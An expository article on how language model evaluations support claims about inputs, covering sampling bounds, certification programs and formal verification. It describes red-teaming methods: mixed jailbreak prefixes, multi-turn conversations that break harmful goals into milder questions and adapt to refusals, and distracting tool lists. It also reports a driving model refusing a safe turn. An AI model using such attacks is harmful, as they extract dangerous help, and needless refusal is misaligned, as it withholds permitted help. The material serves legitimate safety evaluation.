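# Set-based and sample-based coverage in evaluating language model behavior

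## What does it mean for an evaluation to cover a model's inputs?

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To evaluate one, a tester gives it a set of inputs, checks the outputs, and draws a conclusion about how the model will behave in use. The test set is always small compared with the inputs users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. An evaluation's coverage is how far its conclusion extends beyond the inputs tested.

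An evaluation can support two kinds of claim about a model's inputs. The first is that a property holds for every input in a stated region, such as all the sentences made by changing at most two words of one prompt. Evidence for this kind of claim is called set-based coverage. The second is that the property fails at no more than a stated rate when inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution, and evidence for this is called sample-based coverage. Either claim can be true while the other is false, so the first is not just a stricter version of the second.

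"Coverage" has two other technical uses. In statistics, the coverage of an interval is how often the procedure that produces it captures the true value over repeated use. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) write this as at least 1 − α. In neural network testing, neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates above some threshold. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) trace this measure to code coverage in ordinary software.

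### One question, 390,625 wordings

California has had a law since 2018 against bots that pose as human to make a sale or sway an election. To comply, a chatbot has to recognize when a user asks whether it is a bot. Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, collected more than 2,500 ways of asking "are you a robot?" and about as many similar sentences that don't ask this, such as "do you like robots?". Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, later used the same dataset as a test case for mathematical proof. They reasoned that such a law in theory requires 100% accuracy from the detector, the component that classifies whether a user's sentence asks the question.

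Covering a model's inputs is difficult because there are so many possible wordings. Gros and colleagues described the wordings they used with a grammar, a set of lists of interchangeable parts. A toy version with two openings and six nouns yields 12 phrasings, and the full version yields more than 100,000 strings.

The made-up question "Hello, can you please confirm I'm actually chatting with a real person?" has twelve words. If "you", "I'm", "with" and "a" stay fixed and each of the other eight words has five options, including the original, there are 5^8 = 390,625 possible sentences. For example, "Hello" could become hi, hey, howdy or greetings, and "actually" could become really, truly, genuinely or definitely. The options need some care, because small swaps can change what a user is asking. Gros and colleagues label "are you a nice person?" as a question about identity but "are you a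 nice robot?" as ambiguous, since that user may already know they are talking to a robot. Even if all 390,625 sentences did mean the same thing, we would still need a way to know that the detector misreads none of them.

### From prompt to verdict

The detector gives a yes or a no. A chatbot's output is messier, and a claim about it needs a few more terms.

A prompt is the text that a user sends. A model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The software around the model draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Sending the same prompt again will therefore often produce a different response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities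 of its tokens, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 comes up 9% of the time.

Temperature controls how much a model's output varies between runs. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely tokens more often. This matters for safety claims because a model's failure rate is defined only for given settings. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one fixed prompt, they saw no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

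Even at temperature 0, a model on a shared server can respond differently to the same input. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this variation mainly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Outside testers also can't always choose the temperature. Anthropic's restrictions on sampling parameters carry over to Claude Fable 5, according to its migration guide, and LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' models, lists any non-default temperature as an error on Claude Fable 5.1. Testers have to treat responses from such models as random.

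A judge then decides whether a response shows the unwanted behavior. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Every claim about a model's behavior is therefore a claim about the judge's verdicts. One check that Jones and colleagues used for instructions on making chlorine gas was whether the response contained the word "bleach", but a warning about bleach would also contain it. Human labels can be unreliable too. About 40% of the sentences that Gros and colleagues collected from survey respondents did not fit the requested label.

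### The two claims, written out

Call the input region S. The set-based claim is

**for every x in S, the property holds.**

In the running example, S is the list of 390,625 sentences and the property is that the detector outputs "yes" for x. The statement involves no probability, and a single counterexample refutes it.

The sample-based claim needs an input distribution D, a rule that gives each possible prompt a probability of being drawn. Draw a prompt x from D, draw a response y from the model, and let the judge J return 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if not. The claim is

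**Pr[ J(x, y) = 1 ] ≤ p, with confidence 1 − α.**

In words, the probability of failure under D is at most p, and the method that produced this bound gives a correct bound at least a fraction 1 − α of the time. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a lower bound on good behavior, where the probability of a safe response to prompts from a harm-eliciting distribution is at least 0.99. The paper uses probabilities because there are too many possible prompts to test them all. A small research model with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens has about 7 × 10^46 possible ten-token prompts. The tester therefore draws independent prompts from D, counts the good responses, and uses that count and the number of prompts to compute an interval for the true probability of a good response.

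People often confuse p with α. The model's failure probability is p, while α limits the chance that the tester draws a sample that gives a wrong bound on p. A tester who repeated the evaluation many times at α = 0.05, with fresh prompts each time, would get a wrong bound at most about one time in twenty. A 95% confidence level is compatible with a failure probability of one in a million or one in two.

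The symbols also leave out many conditions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists them for one family of guarantees, each of which holds only for a particular model, decoding procedure, set of sampling parameters, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and prompt distribution. If any of these changes, the tester has to compute the guarantee again. The prompt distribution D can contain anything, including jailbreaks (prompts that people craft to get around a model's safety training), as long as it stays the same.

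### Why neither claim implies the other

Suppose a proof shows that no input in S fails. Failures under D can then come only from inputs outside S, so the failure probability is at most 1 − D(S), where D(S) is the probability that an input drawn from D is in S. This bound is strong when nearly all traffic falls in S, but if only 2% does, the failure rate could still be as high as 98%.

Casadio and colleagues encountered almost exactly this problem. They represented each known identity question by its embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a sentence, and drew a tiny cube around each one. A verifier, a program that searches for a proof, established that the detector gives the right answer everywhere inside 88.67% of the 3,400 cubes. They then generated 144,500 reworded questions with typos, dropped words and similar changes. Only 2,821 (1.95%) fell inside any cube. Judging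 by the proofs alone, they write, would mean choosing "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless results".

Gros and colleagues turned the robot dataset's grammar into a detector that checks whether the grammar can produce a given sentence. By construction, the detector recognizes all of those 100,000-odd strings, which is a set-based guarantee. On new sentences from 31 crowd workers, it caught 47.6% of the identity questions. BERT, a general-purpose language model that they trained for the task, caught 93.7%, though it had no such guarantee.

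A good average also doesn't guarantee that a model handles every input correctly. BERT labeled 95.5% of the main test set correctly, yet it misclassified "r u an machine" and "please tell me you are a person" with high confidence. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied far smaller rates, between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran their models at temperature 0, where a given prompt either always produces a particular output or never does, so a rate of one in a million comes entirely from prompts that produce it every time.

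If the detector misreads exactly one of the 390,625 sentences, and all of them are equally likely, the failure probability is about 2.6 in a million. But people do not pick wordings uniformly, and someone who has found the bad sentence can send it repeatedly. Wu and Hilton make the same point about jailbreaks, arguing that a change in the distribution, especially one that an adversary chooses, can make a very rare input common. A sampled bound on the failure probability can rule out any misreading in the region only if it falls below the probability of the least likely sentence there. The next section calculates how many failure-free samples that takes.

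### Which prompt arrives, and which response the model gives

The failure probability reflects two sources of randomness, the prompt a user sends and the response the model samples. Jones and colleagues separate them with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one fixed prompt produces the behavior when the model samples a response. The failure probability is the average of the elicitation probabilities over D, so it doesn't show how much they vary from prompt to prompt.

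Suppose chatbot A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while chatbot B has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt. A tester who draws prompts at random and takes one response to each cannot tell them apart, however large the sample, because each response has a 1% chance of being a failure in both cases. But if a user sends the same prompt a hundred times, chatbot A will fail either every time or never, while chatbot B has about a 63% chance of failing at least once. To tell them apart, the tester needs repeated responses to the same prompt.

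*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) defines total variance as the sum of data variance, which comes from the choice of question, and prediction variance, which comes from the sampling of answers. All of chatbot A's variance (0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099) is data variance, while all of chatbot B's is prediction variance. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the prediction variance. A tester who reruns one test set five times and gets nearly the same score has therefore learned about response sampling, but not about questions outside the set. Wang accepts that this is sometimes enough, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public.

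Real models show both patterns. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question. When judging whether arguments are logically valid, they varied more on any one question and were fairly consistent from question to question. NIST also separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population because the choice of questions adds to it.

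A set-based claim over prompts involves no chance about which prompt arrives. It still has to deal with sampled responses, either by fixing the output or by building a probability into the property, as in "for every x in S, the elicitation probability is below 10%". Published work combines the options in several ways:

| Work | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Casadio and colleagues | every point in a region | fixed (a classifier) |
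| Wu and Hilton | drawn from D | fixed (temperature 0) |
| Nazeri and colleagues | one fixed prompt | sampled |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | drawn from D | sampled |

*BEAVER* (2025) combines the two kinds of claim. For each prompt, it computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a bad response, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from sampling the prompts. In one experiment, a prompt counted as risky if the model would output an email address from the leaked Enron set with probability above 10%. Using 300 adversarial prompts per task, *BEAVER* found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompt distribution was risky for each of five models. Raising the confidence level to 99% lowered the bounds by only one or two percentage points.

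The robot-question detector is simpler than a chatbot because it always returns the same answer to the same sentence. Every elicitation probability is therefore 0 or 1, and only the user's choice among the 390,625 wordings is random.

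## What can be concluded from a random sample of prompts?

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 wordings at random from the list of 390,625, with every wording equally likely on every draw, and the detector answers "yes" to all of them. The detector could still misread some of the wordings that weren't drawn. The tester can bound how many by calculating how likely a worse detector would have been to pass the same test.

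Let p be the failure probability. One draw passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the tester rules out every value of p at which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the claim after n clean draws is

**p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence.**

For 1,000 draws, the bound is 0.299%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

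Since 0.299% of 390,625 is 1,168, the detector could still misread about 1,170 sentences. Larger samples bring that number down:

| Clean draws | Upper bound on the failure probability | Sentences that could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 22,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 1,170 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 117 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 11 |
| 1.17 million | 1 in 390,625 | none |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | none |

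Ruling out even one misread sentence with 95% confidence takes about 1.17 million random draws without an error, three times the number of sentences. Running the detector once on every sentence takes only 390,625 checks and settles the question, because the detector always gives the same answer to the same sentence. Even if the random draws never repeated a sentence, the tester would have to check 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding a single misread sentence.

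Sampling makes more sense when nobody can list the inputs. The formula for the bound doesn't include the number of possible prompts, so 1,000 clean draws give the same 0.30% bound whether the distribution covers 390,625 prompts or 10^46. In either case, a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean draws, and a service that handles a billion prompts a day could meet that bound and still fail 1,000 times a day. A later section covers estimators designed to measure rarer failures with fewer draws.

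### When some draws fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, extends this reasoning to any number of failures. Suppose k of n draws fail. The upper limit, p_U, is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would have a chance of only α/2. The lower limit, p_L, is the one at which k or more failures would have that chance:

**Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n − i) = α/2**

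**Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) · p_L^i · (1 − p_L)^(n − i) = α/2**

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n draws fail. Ten failures in 1,000 draws give a 95% interval from 0.48% to 1.83%, or about 1,880 to 7,150 failing sentences.

A two-sided interval gives each limit half of the allowed error, so its upper limit after a run with no failures is slightly looser than a one-sided bound. In the version that Nazeri and colleagues use, the upper limit after n draws with no failures is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or 0.37% for 1,000 draws instead of 0.30%. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work here. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

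The tester also has to fix n in advance. If a model fails on 0.3% of prompts, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. A tester who discards every sample that contains a failure and draws a new one therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one failure-free sample within 20 attempts.

### Related prompts

The formulas assume independent draws. Suppose instead that the 1,000 prompts are 50 questions, each reworded 20 times. If all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, the tester has only 50 independent results, and the bound after a run with no failures is 5.8% rather than the 0.30% that 1,000 independent prompts would give.

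In less extreme cases, statisticians divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 95 independent ones and the bound is roughly 3.1%. With ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 345, and the bound is roughly 0.9%. However, ρ can't be estimated from a sample with no failures, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count questions rather than prompts.

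Repeated responses to one prompt form a group too. In terms of Wang's 2025 split between data variance and prediction variance, the variance of an average score is

**(data variance) / (prompts) + (prediction variance) / (prompts × responses per prompt).**

For a fixed total number of responses, using more prompts with fewer responses each can reduce the uncertainty in the estimate and never increases it. Chatbot A from the previous section always fails on 1% of prompts, so ten responses to each of 100 prompts give no more information than one response to each. Chatbot B has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt, so all 1,000 responses add information. Of the two tasks in NIST's 2026 report, judging arguments produced results closer to chatbot B's, so repeating questions would have narrowed the error bars more for that task than for the other.

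### The distribution, the model and the judge

The bound applies to the probability that the detector misreads a random draw, and it can be converted into a number of wordings only because every wording is equally likely to be drawn. Suppose instead that users choose one of 10,000 common wordings 99.8% of the time. A tester who samples from real traffic and sees no errors in 1,000 draws can't rule out that the detector misreads all of the other 380,625 wordings.

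Testers also have to sample from the distribution they name, which is awkward if they want to find failures as well as estimate how often they occur. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of choosing 200 test inputs for DistilBERT, a small text classifier. On a set of movie reviews, simple random sampling found about 22 errors. A method that used the classifier's confidence to pick inputs found about 79, but it gave worse estimates of accuracy. Treating 79 out of 200 as the error rate would give 40%, when the true rate was 11%.

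The model must also stay fixed. If a company updates its chatbot halfway through 1,000 clean draws, only 500 of them apply to the new version, and the bound for that version is 0.60%. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations breaks independence, because each response can depend on the previous prompts.

Judge errors are harder to deal with, because a larger sample doesn't remove them. Suppose the tester replaces the detector with a chatbot and has a classifier judge whether each reply admits to being a bot. If the judge catches a share s of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good replies, the rate of flagged replies is

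**s · p + f · (1 − p).**

If the judge catches 60% of failures (s = 60%) and raises no false alarms, 1,000 replies without a flag put an upper bound of 0.30% on the flagged rate, but only 0.50% on the true failure probability. The second bound is higher still if s is uncertain. If the tester estimated s by hand-labeling 50 failures, of which the judge caught 30, the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for s is 45%, which raises the bound on the failure probability to 0.66%. False alarms raise the flagged rate. If the true failure probability is 0.1% and the judge catches 60% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good replies, about 94% of the flags are false.

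This correction also assumes that the judge misses failures at the same rate on every kind of prompt. If the judge never recognizes failures in Spanish, even a large sample can't bound how often the model fails in Spanish.

### Prompt distributions written as programs

Most chatbots have no agreed list of prompts to sample from. Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign instead write a program that generates prompts at random, and this program defines the input distribution. They run it a fixed number of times, have a judge mark each result, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, which they call a certificate.

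*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of certification to social bias. The prompts come in sets that differ only in the group they mention, such as a request to complete a sentence about a male or a female engineer. The program draws a random prefix and puts it in front of every prompt in the set, and a detector compares the responses. One kind of prefix is a string of random tokens. Another mixes the instructions of a known jailbreak with those of other jailbreaks and randomly swaps a few tokens. A third adds noise to a jailbreak's embedding, which is possible only for models with open weights. Each certificate uses 50 randomly drawn prefixes.

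On 250 sets of prompts about gender, the mixed jailbreaks exposed bias that a fixed test missed. GPT-4's responses were unbiased 99.8% of the time with no prefix and 99.9% with the original jailbreak. With the mixed jailbreaks, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased response were 80% and 96%. For Mistral-7B, these bounds were 22% and 42%, although its responses were unbiased 100% of the time with no prefix. On 48 sets about race, however, the mixed jailbreaks were less effective against Mistral-7B than the original. Its responses were unbiased 72.9% of the time with the original, while the average bounds with the mixed jailbreaks were 85% and 99%.

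These results depend heavily on the detector, which agreed with human judgments of bias on the gender prompts in 76% of cases. If it also disagreed with people on 24% of the certified responses, always by missing bias, then a certificate that the detector would judge at least 93% of responses unbiased would guarantee only that people would judge at least 69% unbiased. The detector also counts many refusals as unbiased, so a model can get a good certificate by declining to answer.

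*Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) found that reading comprehension improved with model size across the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models, with Mistral the weakest. In the group's later medical version of this test, a program starts from a graph of more than 100,000 medical entities and picks a drug, a disease that the drug treats and a disease for which it is dangerous. The program then writes a question asking which drug fits both facts, with one right answer and three wrong ones. Responses are easier to judge here than in tests for bias, because the program already has the correct answer and only has to match text.

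Conversations need a more elaborate program. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime. For each goal they generated 100 milder questions and linked questions with similar meanings in a graph. A conversation is a sequence of these questions, and it counts as a failure if GPT-4o, acting as the judge, finds that any response reveals the harmful target. They tried four ways of choosing the sequence, with 50 conversations per goal for each. The table gives the median 95% bounds on the failure probability over the 40 cybercrime goals for four of the six models:

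| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Path through linked questions | Path ending close to the goal | Next question depends on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |

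Fifty conversations without a failure give an interval of 0.0–7.1%. DeepSeek-R1 did worst with random questions and jailbreaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 did best with them. Claude's upper bound with them, 20.5%, is barely above its lower bound of 19.5% for paths that end close to the goal. A model's "certified" risk therefore depends heavily on the program that generates the conversations. In the last column, each model faces a different set of conversations because the questions depend on its own refusals.

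Wang and colleagues also compared their lower bounds with failure rates on ordinary tests. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower bound was more than 5 percentage points above the failure rate on single questions in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and method. Part of that gap arises because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. If each question had an independent 10% chance of causing a failure, a five-question conversation would have a 41% chance. The lower bound was more than 5 points above the failure rate on fixed five-question conversations in only 22 of the 160 combinations. Most of the extra risk therefore seems to come from testing conversations instead of single questions, and less from sampling the conversations at random.

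*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) studies agents that choose which software tool to use, and builds the distribution from competing tools. Over several rounds, a language model proposes new tools to add to the list based on the agent's previous choice, and a filter keeps only those that a real publisher could release. Across four open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, the study identified five ways to distract an agent. For each, the upper bound on the probability of a correct choice was below the lower bound with a harmless list.

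*Lumos* turns this approach into a programming language. In the conversation test, a Lumos program picks a question from the graph, then an unused neighbor, then another. It sends each question to the model with the conversation so far and returns "pass" only if the judge model rates every response safe. The language repeats the program from the same starting state and computes the interval. It can also combine sampled prompts with *BEAVER*'s guaranteed bounds for each prompt. To keep the runs independent, Chaudhary and colleagues require that outside tools never change and keep no state between runs, so a judge model needs a new session for each run.

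Chaudhary and colleagues used it to test models that answer questions about images from a driving simulator, with 200 scenes per test. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL was right with a probability between 78% and 88% in clear weather, but between 3% and 10% in heavy rain. The road was always clear in this test, so the correct answer was always "yes". In the failure they show, the model advised against turning because of poor visibility. When asked whether the car needed to stop, the model did better in the rain, and the bounds on its probability of being right rose from 49–61% to 79–90%. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the right-turn failures in rain as unsafe, but even if the interval is accurate, it may be better evidence of excessive caution than of danger.

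### Is a confidence interval a certificate?

In verification, a certificate is normally a proved statement about every input in a region. The Illinois certificates are instead sample-based claims, and the bias study states that its certificates describe average behavior. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that every model will fail somewhere in a large enough space of conversations, so a failure probability can show which model is safer when a yes-or-no guarantee can't.

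That is a good reason to estimate a probability, but it doesn't make the estimate stronger than one from any other random sample of 50. Anyone who draws 50 questions at random from a large benchmark can compute the same kind of interval with the same confidence. The programs add a distribution with far more prompts than a benchmark could list, and they can generate fresh prompts for each test, so a model can't have memorized them in training. Because the distribution is written as code, critics can also read it and propose a different one.

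The word "certify" still encourages people to read too much into the results. Wang and colleagues write that an interval of 40% to 60% implies that at least 40% of the possible conversations can lead to a catastrophic response. This follows only if all conversations are equally likely. If one conversation had a 40% chance of being drawn, it alone could account for the whole lower bound. Each model also gets 272 intervals on the main set of goals, one for each combination of goal and method. At 95% confidence, we would expect up to about 14 to miss the true value.

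In *Keeping chatbots free of biases*, a Siebel School news article, Singh points out that safe answers on a small benchmark don't guarantee ethical ones in diverse real-world situations. The same objection applies to a certificate, since its authors chose the distribution of prompts and real users may send different prompts. A later section covers how far such evidence applies to changed inputs.

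Certificates support firmer conclusions when they show a high failure rate. If a model fails in at least 72% of conversations from some distribution, and the judge is right, then failing conversations exist, however the distribution was chosen. A low failure rate is evidence only about the distribution that was sampled. Even for that distribution, fifty draws can't establish a very low rate, because the two-sided upper bound is still 7.1% when there are no failures.

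## How can a property be proved for every input in a region?

A detector can pass any finite set of tests and still fail on an input outside the set. To draw a conclusion about every input in a region, the tester has to know something about how the detector behaves between the tested points.

A known limit on how fast a detector's score changes can be enough to prove its answer for every input in a region. Suppose the detector answers "yes" when the score is positive, and the score never changes by more than 3 per unit of distance between inputs. If one input scores 0.7, every input within a distance of 0.2 scores at least 0.7 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the answer is "yes" throughout that region. Without the limit, even a million tests would prove nothing about the inputs between them.

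*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found that in 90.66% of the regions studied, a text classifier resisted random word changes with a probability above 0.9. Yet almost every region also contained sentences close to the original that fooled the classifier, though they made up only a very small share of the possible changes.

The alternative is to check every input, which works for 390,625 sentences but soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. If an attacker can append any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 to a prompt, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible endings. At a billion checks a second, testing them all would take about 3 × 10^77 years.

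### Interval bound propagation

Anyone who has a network's weights can write out its computation as a sequence of simple operations. Interval bound propagation runs this sequence on ranges instead of single numbers. At each operation, it computes a range that is sure to contain every possible result.

Take a detector with two inputs, a between 0.2 and 0.5 and b between −0.1 and 0.3, and the score 2a − b + 0.1:

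- 2a lies in [0.4, 1.0].
- −b lies in [−0.3, 0.1], because the minus sign swaps the two ends.
- 2a − b + 0.1 lies in [0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1, 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1] = [0.2, 1.2].

The score is positive at every point in the region, so the detector always outputs "yes" there. The proof takes three steps, although the region contains infinitely many points.

Word choices work in a similar way. If a detector assigns a number to each word and adds the numbers up, the lowest score of any sentence is the sum of the lowest number at each position. In the running example, a verifier would compare the five options at each of eight positions, 40 numbers in all, instead of scoring 390,625 sentences.

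Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, apply the method to neural networks. They enclose the allowed substitutions in a shape with a known list of corners. Each unit in the first layer reaches its lowest and highest values at corners, so they only have to check those points. They then pass the resulting ranges through the remaining layers to bound each label's score. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed substitution can change the answer. The whole check takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

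Interval bounds are sound but often loose, because interval arithmetic treats the inputs to each operation as if they varied independently. For example, if a lies in [0.2, 0.5], a − a is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0.2 − 0.5, 0.5 − 0.2] = [−0.3, 0.3].

This can make a proof fail even when the property is true. Consider a small network with two hidden units:

**h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a − b), score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3**

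ReLU is a common network operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With the same ranges for a and b, h₁ lies in [0.1, 0.8] and h₂ in [0, 0.6], so the interval bound on the score is [−0.2, 1.1]. The true minimum is 0.1, so the detector always answers "yes", but the interval bound is too loose to prove it.

Interval bounds get looser with each layer. According to Casadio and colleagues, they typically can't prove anything useful about networks with more than ten layers.

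### Tighter bounds and complete solvers

A verifier can get tighter bounds by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. In the small network, a − b lies between −0.1 and 0.6, and over that range ReLU(a − b) is never above the straight line (6/7)(a − b + 0.1). Since a + b is always positive, h₁ is simply a + b. Substituting both into the score gives

**score ≥ (a + b) − (6/7)(a − b + 0.1) + 0.3 = (1/7)a + (13/7)b + 1.5/7.**

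The lowest value of this expression in the region is about 0.06, which is positive, so the proof is complete. The proof works because most of the a in h₁ cancels the a in h₂, a cancellation that interval arithmetic does not account for. A verifier called CROWN carries such linear bounds through a whole network.

Linear bounds can still be too loose. A complete solver avoids this by splitting the problem into cases until it finds either a proof or a counterexample. For the small network, two cases are enough. If a ≥ b, the score is 2b + 0.3, which is at least 0.1. If a < b, then h₂ is zero and the score is a + b + 0.3, which is at least 0.4. The score is therefore always positive, and its true minimum is 0.1.

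Branch and bound automates this procedure. The solver first computes bounds and stops if they show whether the property holds. Otherwise it picks a ReLU, considers its two cases separately, and repeats. Marabou, the complete solver that Casadio and colleagues used, turns the network into a system of linear inequalities in which each ReLU has two alternatives.

The amount of computation can double with each ReLU that the bounds leave undecided. The robot-question detector that Casadio and colleagues verified has only 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, but 128 undecided ReLUs would allow 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, combinations. Good bounds rule out many of these early, but the worst-case computation still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

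The extra work can help prove more regions on small networks. Casadio and colleagues tested several verifiers on the same classifier of medical questions and the same regions around known questions. ERAN, which relies on bounds alone, proved 57% of the regions. Marabou proved 82%, and α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, proved 88%. At least 31% of the regions were therefore free of errors even though ERAN couldn't prove it. When an incomplete verifier fails to find a proof, the reason may be the verifier's limits rather than an error in the network.

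### From word lists to transformers

In 2019, Huang and colleagues brought interval bounds to text classifiers, as did Jia and colleagues in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Both groups also trained with the bounds, adding a penalty that pushed the networks toward weights that are easier to verify. In 2020, Welbl and colleagues used interval bounds to prove a different property, that a model doesn't become more confident when someone deletes words from its input.

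Most later work on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, allowed any small movement of a word's embedding instead of listing substitutions. The table gives model sizes from Casadio and colleagues' survey:

| Work | Allowed changes | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2019 | word substitutions | about 100,000 parameters |
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | character and word substitutions | about 100,000 parameters |
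| Shi and colleagues, 2020 | small movements of embeddings | transformers with about 1 million parameters |
| Bonaert and colleagues, 2021 | small movements of embeddings | transformers with about 1 million parameters |

Transformers are harder to verify because of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. An attention layer multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from another to get a score for each pair, then converts the scores into weights. When the input can vary, both factors in each product can vary.

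Shi and colleagues bounded each product with a plane. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy is at most x and at most y. At x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the product is 0.09, the bound x gives 0.9, and the bound y gives 0.1. At x = 0.1 and y = 0.9, the bound x is tighter, so a verifier that always uses the same bound will be far off in part of the region. Using the smaller bound at each point would be tighter, but the result would no longer be a single plane, and the number of flat pieces would grow exponentially from layer to layer.

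Bonaert and colleagues used zonotopes, shapes that record how several quantities vary together, so that a − a is exactly zero. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead take a weighted average of the two planes, x and y. Any such average is also a sound upper bound on xy, so they can use the optimization methods that train networks to search for the weights that give the tightest result for the whole network.

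They tested this on ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, including TinyBERT, a compact language model. In each of the 1,400 tasks, they let the embedding of one word move and looked for the largest distance for which they could prove that the label stays the same. With one layer, their bounds were about as good as those of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, the proved distance was up to 3.6 times as large. But on one dataset, the search took an average of 16 minutes for six-layer models, compared with 11 seconds for the older method.

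This is progress, but the regions are still small. They let only one word vary at a time, while the running example changes eight. Proving the property up to some distance also doesn't show whether any synonym lies within that distance.

### What stops these proofs from reaching large models

According to Casadio and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters. The base version of BERT has about 110 million, and current language models have billions. Casadio and colleagues doubt that verifiers will ever be able to handle models as large as the current ones. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) splits verification across many processors with two techniques that developers already use for large models. Adding hardware this way can make room for larger networks, but it doesn't tighten loose bounds.

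Part of the difficulty is mathematical. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that finding the worst case for a single attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if both can vary anywhere within a box. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can solve every such problem, or even guarantee an answer within 1/200 of the output's range when the attention scores can move by a moderate amount.

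The problem is easier when the region is a list of options for each word, and Ataei shows that the exact worst case for one attention head is quick to compute. Suppose each word in the running example is one token and the head attends from the last word. Each of the five options for that word must be compared with 40 candidates: the word itself, four fixed words, and five options for each of seven others. The calculation therefore needs only 200 scores to cover all 390,625 sentences. After one layer, however, the numbers at each position also depend on the other words, so a short list for each position no longer describes them.

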